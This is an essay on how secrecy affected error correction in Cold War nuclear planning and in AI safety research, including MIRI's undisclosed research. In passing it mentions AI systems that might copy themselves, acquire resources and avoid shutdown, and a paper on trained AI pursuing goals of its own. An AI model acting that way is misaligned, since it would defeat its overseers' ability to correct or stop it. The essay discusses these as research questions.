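Even the advice of outside panels was in dispute. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that a report by one such panel, the O'Neill committee, supported Safeguard. Sidney Drell, a member of the panel, answered that it had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter on the debate, opens with both statements.

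The opponents' best argument relied less on secret information. Safeguard depended on a few large radars, and an attacker could disable it by destroying them. It was also useful only within a narrow range of Soviet strength. Enough Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by a small Soviet force even without a defence, and a somewhat larger force would overwhelm Safeguard. Doty thought that basing the calculations on about 500 Soviet missiles had made the best possible case for the system.

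According to the Federation of American Scientists, however, these opponents included four presidential science advisers, a former Pentagon research director and Herbert Scoville, formerly of the CIA. They could argue well in public partly because they had once studied such weapons in secret.

### A professional society judges the analysts

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research is the American name for the kind of work Blackett had done in the war. Wohlstetter belonged to the society and his opponents did not. Rathjens, Steven Weinberg and Jerome Wiesner, all of MIT, refused to take part. A committee of six investigated for 21 months, and the society's officers and council voted eight to five to release its report.

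The committee judged the opponents' analyses "often inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error". It found that Rathjens had left out data that would have weakened his case, and that Wiesner and Weinberg had presented some unofficial calculations as official. It praised Wohlstetter's work. Near the end of its 63 pages on the debate, the committee also criticised the administration for avoiding the basic issue of how easily an enemy could counter the defence.

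Wiesner, Weinberg and Rathjens replied with a 26-page statement, which The Harvard Crimson reported in *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971). They called the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" they knew of. The society's journal then printed 19 letters from others as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Kistiakowsky, Scoville and Herbert York complained that the committee had studied the narrow issues Wohlstetter suggested and ignored whether Safeguard would work. The physicist Richard Garwin compared the inquiry to a court without rules or safeguards.

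Garwin also objected to where the committee placed the burden of proof. One disputed tactic was a "pin-down" attack, in which submarine missiles would explode above the silos to stop Minuteman from launching until heavier missiles arrived. The committee wanted anyone who doubted that this would work to examine every reasonable version of the tactic and show that none would succeed. It held Wohlstetter's argument about reprogramming to a much lower standard, accepting it because he had not claimed that either country could yet do it.

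The inquiry had serious defenders. Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, pointed out that the committee had invited the three MIT scientists to contribute and had sent them a draft four months before publication. He said that nobody had shown any of the committee's findings to be wrong. Another correspondent, Paul Gottfried, argued that ordinary peer review could not do the inquiry's job, because referees don't check newspaper articles or transcripts of congressional testimony. That gap is real, but a society that wants to fill it needs rules set before the case begins and judges whom both sides accept, and ORSA had neither.

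The report changed few minds. Among the people Doty knew who understood the technical questions, every opponent of the ABM criticised the report, and every supporter but one favoured it. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulated the society and predicted that experts would be more careful in front of Congress. Doty feared that fewer experts would be willing to testify.

The explanation from Philip Morse, the society's first president, best fits the view that secrecy was secondary. He had directed the US Navy's operations research in the Second World War. His analysts found that weapons usually performed about three times worse in battle than their designers had estimated, and that predictions could be wrong by a factor of ten until combat data arrived. Nobody had such data on nuclear war, so Morse wrote that people who argued over an error of 5 or 25% in the calculated losses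 were "not arguing scientifically". Releasing every secret file would not have solved this problem, because the data did not exist.

Morse also protested that the report implied that people with access to secret information "must always be right" in their assumptions. So the problem he saw with secrecy was that people deferred to those who held the secrets.

Outside criticism did have some effect. Doty credits the opponents with helping to persuade Congress in 1970 to drop what was left of the nationwide defence. Garwin thought the Pentagon had come to believe, several years late, that a cheaper defence designed for the silos would protect them better. Even the inquiry had some use, because GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reprinted the society's guidelines for good analysis in a report on computer war games.

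### Criticism of AI safety in public

The main arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe are at least as public as Schelling's were. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the published work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a freely available 2016 paper. If errors in this reasoning persist, weak uptake, informal venues or social pressure are more likely causes than secrecy.

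Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) shows how open such an argument can be. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, broke the case into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied them (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. The third number is the chance that AI systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that look attractive but have the wrong ones. A reader who thinks 10% is more reasonable than 40% can substitute it and get a total of 1.3%. Carlsmith published reviews by people who thought his total far too high or far too low, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

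Openness did not produce agreement, though. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, spend weeks reading, forecasting and discussing why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants were competent and had both the time and each other's full arguments, so secrecy about arguments does not explain the gap. The study cannot show which group failed to correct an error, because nobody knows the right answer.

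In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They described a community that recruits people and produces knowledge through the same institutions. Many of its members share ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study to warn about monoculture, since the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and a fairly small group has great influence on policy.

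A newcomer may depend on one network for an education, a job, a grant and an audience. The network can publish everything and still have too few critics with nothing to lose, so it would fail Longino's conditions without any secrecy. Ahmed and colleagues describe how such a culture works, but they do not measure how often it rejects sound criticism. Critics outside the network may not be heard either. *Mind the Gap!* treats AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses more on present harms, as research silos that often share terms but differ in motivation and scope.

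In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of existential risk relied too much on one "techno-utopian" outlook, which combined transhumanism, utilitarian ethics and a strong concern for the far future. They wanted a wider range of people to decide which risks matter. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they said that they had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish, and that some colleagues had feared the paper would put off funders.

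One reply to the paper is that the case for reducing these risks does not depend on that outlook. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) had already defended it on several moral grounds, including duties to people alive today. Another reply is that the post appeared on the movement's own forum, where readers debated it at length, and that the movement held a contest in 2022 with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of itself. Both replies have some force, but a prize shows only that people will listen. Cremer complained in *Vox* in 2023 that the movement's leaders had heard proposals for reform, including hers, and had acted on few of them. She is an interested party, as Wohlstetter was, and nobody has systematically tracked which criticisms of AI safety led to changes.

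### Open theory and closed evidence

A published theory can still rest on evidence that its critics cannot see. Anyone could read Wohlstetter's claim that deterrence was delicate, but how delicate it was in a given year depended on secret facts about bases and missiles. Doty thought a pin-down attack was far beyond Soviet abilities, but admitted that only classified data could show this in detail. Even the public dispute over the ABM was partly closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Charges Administration Misrepresents Soviet Threat* (1972) mentions that Foster debated an outside opponent of the ABM in a secret session of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

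The same can happen to Carlsmith's third premise. A philosopher can question its wording without any data, but whether its probability is closer to 10% or 40% depends partly on how real AI systems behave in training, and companies hold much of that evidence. *Epistemic Norms* proposes that researchers document their claims, disclose the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and share the materials behind their work. These rules would help critics who need the data, but would do little to help them assess an argument that is already public.

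The forecasters in the 2024 study ran into the same difficulty. They looked for events that could happen by 2030 and narrow their disagreement. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar evaluator that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. All 22 forecasters had access to the argument for why that finding would matter, but an evaluator can make the finding only if a company lets it test the system.

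## Errors in nuclear planning that outsiders found late

If secrecy keeps mistakes from being corrected, errors in secret work should last longer than errors in open work, and should be corrected soon after outsiders see the evidence. A few cases from American nuclear planning can be used to check this, because historians know roughly when someone first noticed the error and when the government acted. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for a delay if people with full access knew about the error and didn't fix it, or if scientists working in the open missed it too.

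### The missing fires

Throughout the Cold War, American planners calculated the damage from a nuclear bomb's blast but left out the fires it would start, even though they knew fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. A planner who counts only blast may assign several bombs to a target that the fire from one would burn down. Lynn Eden argues in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that the government therefore underestimated its weapons and built far more warheads than its war plans required.

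The omission became more serious as bombs became more powerful. *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (Postol, 1986) explains why. Blast energy fills a volume, so the distance at which it reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so in clear air the distance at which it can start fires grows with the square root. A one-megaton bomb has 80 times the yield that Postol assumed for the Hiroshima bomb, so its blast reaches about 4.3 times as far and its heat up to 8.9 times as far, though haze and cloud absorb some of the heat.

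Ignoring fire was thus a smaller mistake in 1945 than in 1960, but specialists disagree about how small. The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), reviewing Eden's *Whole World on Fire* for *Physics Today*, says that maps of Hiroshima show that blast destroyed a far larger area than fire did. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, say that the fire damage extended well beyond the blast damage.

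Postol estimated that on a clear day a one-megaton bomb could start fires across a circle 12 kilometres in radius, about forty times the area that burned at Hiroshima. The blast would flatten a wooden house about 6.5 kilometres away, so the fires would cover more than three times the area where blast alone would destroy ordinary homes. He called the outer edge of his circle highly speculative. FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes a higher estimate from Eden, that a firestorm would extend two to five times farther than blast damage.

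The government estimated deaths by assuming that each level of blast pressure would kill the same proportion of people as it had at Hiroshima. Postol's method, which he described as very crude, produced estimates two to four times as high. If one-megaton bombs fell on 100 American cities, he expected 36 to 56 million deaths instead of the official 15 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Superfires’ After Nuclear Attack Could Double Toll*. A president who chose a "limited" attack would also have had little idea how many people it would kill. Postol calculated that a limited attack on industry, not meant to kill large numbers of people, might kill two to three times as many as the government expected from an attack aimed at the population.

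War plans left out fire even though specialists had studied it both openly and in secret. Zimmerman points out that Hans Bethe described the incendiary effects of a hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American* in 1950, in the article that the Atomic Energy Commission had partly censored. In 1957, according to a source cited in *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an official at the commission was already complaining that war planners ignored known weapons effects. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists letters and reports from Eden's research on the subject, many of them sent to her by the physicist Harold Brode. Some are unclassified summaries of fire-research meetings that the Office of Civil Defense held in the 1960s and 1970s. Others are a 1964 study of nuclear fires that stayed secret until 2003, and the first page of a memorandum on fires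 in cities from the Air Force's Physical Vulnerability Division, which worked out how hard targets were to destroy.

Eden argues that organisations get better at what they already do well and leave out what they do badly. *Whole World on Fire* (2005), a review on Atomic Archive, traces the focus on blast to the Air Force's pre-war doctrine of precision bombing, which aimed to knock down particular buildings. Structural engineers then helped design the method for choosing targets and weapons, but no comparable fire experts took part, as Brode (2005) recalled in *Book Review on Fire*. Some of the surveyors who measured the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were annoyed that fire had spoiled their evidence of blast damage.

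The nuclear tests reinforced the planners' habit of relying on blast. John Lewis, who worked on weapons effects from 1951, wrote in the same exchange of letters (*Book Review on Fire*, 2005) that engineers kept their experiments on heat separate from those on structures, and mostly tested simplified structures that did not resemble Japanese buildings. Postol describes how engineers at the Nevada Test Site painted houses white, fitted them with reflective windows and left them without gas or electricity so that they would not burn. Each test of this kind improved the data on blast but added almost nothing about fire, which gave the next planners more reason to rely on blast.

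Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, says she argued "vigorously" against explaining the Air Force's neglect of fire by organisational interests, such as wanting more bombs. Lewis blamed a sort of "group-think" and wrote that there was no conspiracy, since he would have had a role in any.

In the 1980s Brode's team developed a way to predict fire damage that fitted the existing targeting method, and Eden says planners nearly adopted it in the early 1990s. *Book Review on Fire* (Zimmerman, 2005) collects her evidence on why they did not. Brode thought planners could have included fire in their calculations in 1948, 1954 or 1958. Officials kept asking for another year's work and wondered whether the difference in damage justified the cost. Vice Admiral Michael Colley said that "fire is gravy", since the planned attack was already devastating.

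Frankel and colleagues are less critical of the planners. They argue that the military had a good reason to include fire, because each weapon would then count as more effective, but that years of work failed to produce a tool reliable enough for targeting. In its 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, available on Atomic Archive, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment also found no basis for estimating the probability of a mass fire. Technical difficulty is a fair explanation for leaving out fire before Brode's method existed, but a weaker one afterwards. The planners were also partly responsible for the difficulty. Brode, who spent decades refining predictions of blast, agrees with Eden that an equal effort on fire might have changed the early plans.

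Secrecy explains rather little of the delay, which lasted more than fifty years. People with all the necessary clearances knew about fire. Frankel and colleagues mention an unclassified manual that explained part of the targeting method's mathematics, and Postol's 1986 paper appeared in the same public volume as *A Review of the Physics of Large Urban Fires* (Brode and Small, 1986). Open criticism did not persuade the targeting agencies to change their approach. But secrecy may have delayed that criticism. Postol had advised the head of the Navy on nuclear weapons, whereas a fire scientist at a university had no easy way to learn that the war plans ignored fire.

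### Smoke in the upper atmosphere

Planners who left out the fires had no reason to calculate what the smoke would do. Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the question in 1982 in *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), they expected two months of wildfires to spread 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half of the northern hemisphere. They expected noon sunlight at the ground in summer to fall to between a half and a 150th of its normal strength.

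In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues included burning cities in their calculations of how nuclear war would affect temperatures. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, land in the northern hemisphere cooled to about −23 °C. The calculated drop deep inside the continents was about 35 °C, which the warming influence of the oceans would reduce by roughly 30%. Turco coined the name "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

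Frankel and colleagues say that the idea of nuclear winter surprised the Pentagon's scientists, who had been studying weapons effects for decades. But scientists working in the open had missed it too. Physics Today's *Nuclear winter* cites studies of nuclear war and the atmosphere from the Hudson Institute in 1965 and RAND in 1966. Studies from those years mentioned smoke only loosely, and nobody calculated its effect until Crutzen and Birks. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, Crutzen worried that a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report on the worldwide effects of nuclear war had concentrated on dust and had not taken full account of smoke. Smoke's cooling effect was hardly a secret. In 1950 smoke from a forest fire in western Canada had drifted over Washington and cooled it by several degrees.

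The researchers who eventually identified the risk of nuclear winter came from other fields. Crutzen had measured the effects of soot in the atmosphere, and some of Turco's group had modelled the haze that might have killed the dinosaurs. Turco himself was not an outsider, since he worked for the defence contractor R&D Associates. But his group published its work in *Science*, so anyone with a climate model could try to refute it.

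Other scientists soon challenged the 1983 nuclear winter model, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air with no winds to move the smoke. Critics also questioned how much fuel a city contains and how quickly rain would wash the smoke out. In 1985 the National Research Council considered a slightly larger war, of 6,500 megatons, and reported cooling of 10 to 20 °C. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider then used a three-dimensional model that included heat from the oceans. *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, their 1986 article in *Foreign Affairs*, put the average summer cooling over land in the northern middle latitudes at roughly 10 to 15 °C. They thought the most apocalyptic conclusions had become extremely unlikely, though they still feared that failed harvests would starve huge numbers of people.

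Open science therefore took about three years to correct its overstatement, while the targeting agencies ignored fire for more than fifty. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agencies, because a researcher can publish a new estimate much more easily than a military staff can rebuild a war plan. Open debate also did not settle the question. The 1983 paper estimated that the thickest smoke would last three or four weeks. In newer models, sunlight heats the soot and lifts it above the rain, where it can stay for years. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* puts the coldest point two to three years after the war. The first calculations probably overestimated the cooling and greatly underestimated how long it would last.

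Today the dispute is mostly about how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of about the size used on Hiroshima. They assumed that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by an average of 1.25 °C, with effects lasting about ten years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires in a similar war. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and the climate hardly changed. But when they put five million tonnes into their own climate model, they also got cooling of up to 2 °C. The two groups agree fairly well about the effect of a given amount of soot, but their estimates of how much rises high enough differ by a factor of more than twenty. One possible reason is that the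 Los Alamos group based its fuel on an American suburb, which has less to burn than a dense city.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists also tend to divide by employer, with those at universities and civilian agencies predicting severe cooling and those at the weapons laboratories doubting it. He complains that the laboratories do not collaborate with the other scientists, who learn about the laboratories' work from papers and conferences. Ross clearly sympathises with the university scientists, but his complaint also shows that the laboratories publish, so critics can examine at least some of their work.

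In 2025 the National Academies declined to say which side was right. Their committee found some of the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and asked for different groups to run their models on the same assumptions. The people with the largest research budgets had shown little interest in fire for decades, which probably added to the uncertainty. Congress had ordered the study in two parts, one fully public and one in which members with clearances examined secret information about emissions. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

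### Bombs that might explode by accident

Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory in New Mexico were insiders who found an error but failed for years to get it fixed. Sandia designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the switches meant to stop a bomb from exploding in an accident. In 1968 the Pentagon required that a new weapon's chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be below one in a billion over its life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a crash, fire or other accident.

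Sandia's engineers came to doubt that the older weapons were close to this safe. They found that a fire could char a circuit board until its insulation conducted electricity, so current might flow around the safety switches. They solved this by putting the vital electrical parts behind a barrier with two kinds of safety device. A "strong link" let power through only after it received a signal that an accident was very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" failed early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the strong link could break. Weapons with this system began entering service in 1977.

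In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, warned the Atomic Energy Commission in a letter about the safety of the older bombs that aircraft carried. Robert Peurifoy, one of the engineers behind the letter, kept pressing the case until the end of the 1980s, as Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013). The Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons. It kept SRAM, a short-range missile without the modern safety system, on bombers that stood loaded and ready to take off. In September 1980 one of these bombers caught fire in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

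An earlier accident shows how secrecy affected critics outside the programme. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in a book the next year that five of the six safety devices on one of them had failed. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote a secret memorandum that corrected some of Lapp's details but agreed with his main point, that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The memorandum did not become public until 2013, so for more than forty years readers could not check which parts of Lapp's account were right.

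In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that the weapons laboratories were worried about the safety of the SRAM missile and a nuclear artillery shell. Within weeks the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the missiles removed from bombers on alert. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of the whole stockpile. Drell and Foster had publicly disagreed about missile defence two decades earlier, so the panel had some of the range of views that Team B lacked.

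The Drell panel saw secret material and reported publicly to Congress that December. Only about half of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system thirteen years after it entered service. New computer models showed that some warheads had a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion than experts had believed. The panel questioned the design of the Navy's Trident II missile, which packs its warheads around a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate, but the Navy kept the design.

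Sixteen years passed between Fowler's letter and Cheney's order. Officials who could have acted had received the warnings, and the cost of repairs explains much of their reluctance. But secrecy hid their decision from the public and most of Congress, so they faced no political consequences for it. The quick response in 1990 suggests that publicity made a large difference, though the Cold War was also ending, which made it easier to take missiles off alert.

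The government could have released the warning without revealing much that was dangerous. A terrorist might learn something from the design of a switch, but very little from the Drell panel's published finding that half of the stockpile lacked modern switches.

This is the nuclear case most like confidential safety work in an AI company. In both, engineers find a fault, the organisation that would have to pay for the repair decides whether to make it, and outsiders hear about the disagreement only if somebody tells them. Sandia's engineers had the advantage of not working for the Air Force, whereas a safety researcher at an AI company usually has the same employer as the people who want to release the model.

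### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American intelligence greatly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would build long-range missiles. In early 1960 an official estimate put the number the Soviets would have on launchers by mid-1961 at 140 to 200. The actual number was probably about four. John Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, but these were kept in a new security compartment, and Daniel Ellsberg later wrote that few of his colleagues at RAND had the clearance to see them. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the next month a senior Pentagon official told the public that the United States was far ahead. The error lasted about four years, but the compartment can explain only about the last year, because before the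 satellites nobody had photographs of enough Soviet territory to settle the question.

### Errors that secrecy may still hide

Historians can study only the errors that somebody exposed, so the known cases may make secrecy look less harmful than it is. Suppose planners made ten secret errors in 1960, and outsiders found five of them after an average of 20 years and never found the rest. A historian would report an average delay of 20 years. By 2026, however, the ten errors would have stayed secret for an average of 43 years, and that average would still be growing.

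Frankel and colleagues give a reason to think such errors exist. Many surprises in the nuclear tests concerned how military equipment responded to an explosion, and classification still limits what anyone can say publicly about them. The July 1962 test drew public attention because it put out street lights in Honolulu and ruined satellites, but a fault in a missile's electronics would not have.

The record is also biased in favour of openness, because outsiders never hear about the mistakes that insiders find and quietly correct. Some of the best work done in secret is therefore missing. Opening every archive would not fill all the gaps, because engineers took care to prevent some fires, so there are no measurements of them to declassify.

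| Error | Who knew and who exposed it | Delay | For secrecy as the cause | Against secrecy as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire missing from damage estimates | Weapons-effects specialists knew from the 1940s; Postol, Brode and Eden publicised it | More than 50 years | Weak: outsiders could not easily learn what the plans left out | Strong: planners knew, and open criticism did not move them |
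| Smoke missing from studies of nuclear war | Nobody had calculated the effect; Crutzen and Birks raised it, then Turco's group | About 16 years after the first loose mentions | Very weak: secret research missed it | Strong: open research missed it too, and the basic facts were public |
| Older weapons not safe enough in accidents | Sandia's engineers and senior officials knew; the *Washington Post* and the Drell panel exposed it | 16 years after Fowler's letter | Strong: officials acted within weeks of the press reports | Moderate: officials already knew, repairs were expensive and the Cold War was ending |
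| Missile gap | People cleared for satellite photographs knew first; the government announced it | About 4 years, of which the compartment explains about one | Moderate: many analysts could not see the best evidence | Moderate: the evidence did not exist before August 1960 |

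## MIRI's unpublished alignment research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent almost four years on AI safety research that it kept mostly to itself, then announced that the research had largely failed. MIRI is a fairer test than Sandia of whether a closed group finds its own errors, because the people who ran MIRI's research could also stop it. Sandia's engineers knew that older bombs were unsafe, but other people decided whether to fix them.

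Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. They wanted to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI, and assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of aligning such an AI. Its published research was mostly mathematical and dealt with questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

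In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research, which *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* described in general terms. Today's neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a system to reduce its errors. MIRI thought AI built this way would be too opaque to align, and wanted to find new foundations that people could understand from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions. They called their aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

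The update also announced that research would be nondisclosed-by-default. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the usual practice in science, where researchers publish their results unless they have a reason not to. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

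### Four reasons to stop publishing

MIRI worried that an insight into aligning AI might also help people build more powerful AI. It illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers any faster, so a similar discovery would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to inventing programs that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own insights would resemble, and thought it might need a very long time to find out.

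MIRI feared what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, so removing a few details would not have helped. It admitted that the danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to producing AGI, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence the field. Deep learning has advanced so quickly since 2018 that the danger now looks smaller.

MIRI's second reason was that people think more freely in private. Its researchers had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. They reported that their brainstorming went further at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. The only evidence is the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI did not say whether the retreats had produced better results.

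MIRI also thought that half-formed ideas were little use to others. It compared its research to Michael Faraday's notebooks. Faraday explored electromagnetism by intuition and experiment before James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations, and most scientists could reasonably wait for those equations. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, kept meeting people who had read its papers and badly misunderstood their purpose.

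Finally, explaining takes time. MIRI believed it was in a hurry and would reach important insights sooner if its researchers did not feel "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences".

Only the first of these is an infohazard reason. The second began with worries about dangerous ideas, but MIRI said that working in private helped even when those worries turned out to be "paranoid or silly". The other two would apply equally to historians working on a difficult book. None of the four rules out confidential review. A critic who could keep a secret would not have sped up AI, and talking with one for a day takes much less time than writing a paper. Half-formed ideas are also the easiest to abandon, so criticism may be most useful at that stage. MIRI did say that it could share findings with other closed research groups, or with groups it trusted to act for the common good.

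Mill would have been most suspicious of the last reason, since he thought people need pressure to justify their intuitions. MIRI's reasonable answer was that new ideas sometimes need protection before they can survive an argument. When Bensinger (2018) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions*, one reader supported MIRI by quoting the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone gave him confidence in his own judgment. But Grothendieck later published proofs that other mathematicians could check.

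### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five drawbacks of its policy. Attracting and assessing new researchers would be harder, and people elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights. MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and other scientists. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would itself be a burden. MIRI planned to offset the first drawback and was not very worried about the second. It expected to bear the other three in full, so it knowingly gave up outside criticism to work faster.

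Readers on LessWrong pointed out other drawbacks. A doctoral student feared that he would spend his dissertation rediscovering things MIRI already knew. Another reader said that young people who might join MIRI in five years needed something to study now. A third, John Maxwell, described a NASA practice in which three teams write software separately from the same specification, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. He thought AI safety needed several independent teams for the same reason.

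Two readers also questioned the research itself. Maxwell thought that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for the mathematical search for a function's highest or lowest value and for what an agent does when it changes the world to suit its preferences. He believed that these had little in common. Charlie Steiner doubted that new foundations would avoid the complexity of neural networks, because any system that recognises cats has to be complicated. MIRI's researchers may have had good answers to both, but the two readers had been able to raise objections to the research's central concept and main hope from only a few sentences about it.

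Secrecy also weakened a check that MIRI had applied to itself. Scott Garrabrant, who led its older mathematical research, had predicted that research's 2018 progress in each of five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest. His predictions totaled 12, but he scored the published results at 8, with shortfalls in three areas. MIRI explained in its review of the year that more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, so the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. MIRI registered no predictions for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

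### Paying for research that nobody could read

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, originally judged MIRI by its published work. In 2016 it asked outside experts to read MIRI's papers and gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a well-regarded machine-learning researcher had praised a MIRI paper on logical induction. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

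After 2018, experts could read much less of the research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a two-year grant of $2,652,500 to MIRI, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, nearly three times as much. Both times, a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy's public explanation was that it saw the pros and cons much as before. Committee members may have had good private reasons to trust MIRI, but donors who relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion could not see those reasons, so they had to trust the committee as well as MIRI.

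A writer using the name Larks reviewed AI safety organisations each year for prospective donors, based largely on what each organisation had published. Larks saw a dilemma in secret research. Funding anyone who says his work is too dangerous to show will attract charlatans and people doing very little, but refusing to do so gives honest researchers a financial reason to publish dangerous ideas. Larks had donated to MIRI for years but declined to in 2018, citing its lack of disclosure and its already large budget and reserves. The reviews have since ended, and a later survey, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, is not mainly intended to guide donors.

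The two donors faced the same lack of evidence and responded in opposite ways. Confidential review could have helped both. An expert whom MIRI and its donors trusted could have read the research and reported only whether it was worth continuing.

### "Largely failed"

In 2018 MIRI wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In its review of that year, it described progress as "steady and significant", though slower than it wanted. By December 2019 it still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

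A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) included a statement from Soares that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether the cause was how MIRI had done the research, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

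This is evidence that a closed group can correct itself. Kantrowitz expected powerful people in secret projects to protect their cherished errors, but Soares and Yudkowsky publicly gave up on research that they had helped invent and raised millions of dollars to pursue. It took them less than four years, while Sandia's engineers waited sixteen years for the Pentagon to act on their warning.

However, a shortage of results is the easiest kind of failure for insiders to notice. If MIRI had instead produced an elegant theory with a hidden mistake, its researchers would have thought they were succeeding and had no obvious reason to stop. They would have needed someone else to find the mistake.

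Other researchers also learned very little from the failure, because each of Soares's possible explanations has a different implication. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another team should try again. If the subject is too hard, other teams should expect to fail too. If the theory was wrong, people should re-examine whatever else MIRI based on it. Insiders could weigh these explanations having seen the work, but outsiders had only a few paragraphs to go on, so the data that Clark had hoped for consisted mainly of MIRI's judgment of its own work.

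Outsiders cannot check whether publishing the research would have changed the outcome. A critic might have found a fatal flaw in 2018 and saved MIRI two years of work, or a mathematician elsewhere might have supplied a missing idea. Perhaps hardly anyone would have read it, since few machine-learning researchers had taken much interest in MIRI's earlier published theories.

The research MIRI published in those years offers a rough comparison. In 2019 an intern, three outside collaborators and Garrabrant released *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which explained how training might produce an AI that pursues a goal of its own instead of the one its makers trained it for. The paper did not solve alignment either, but researchers at other organisations could build on it. They adopted its terms and argued about how likely such an AI was.

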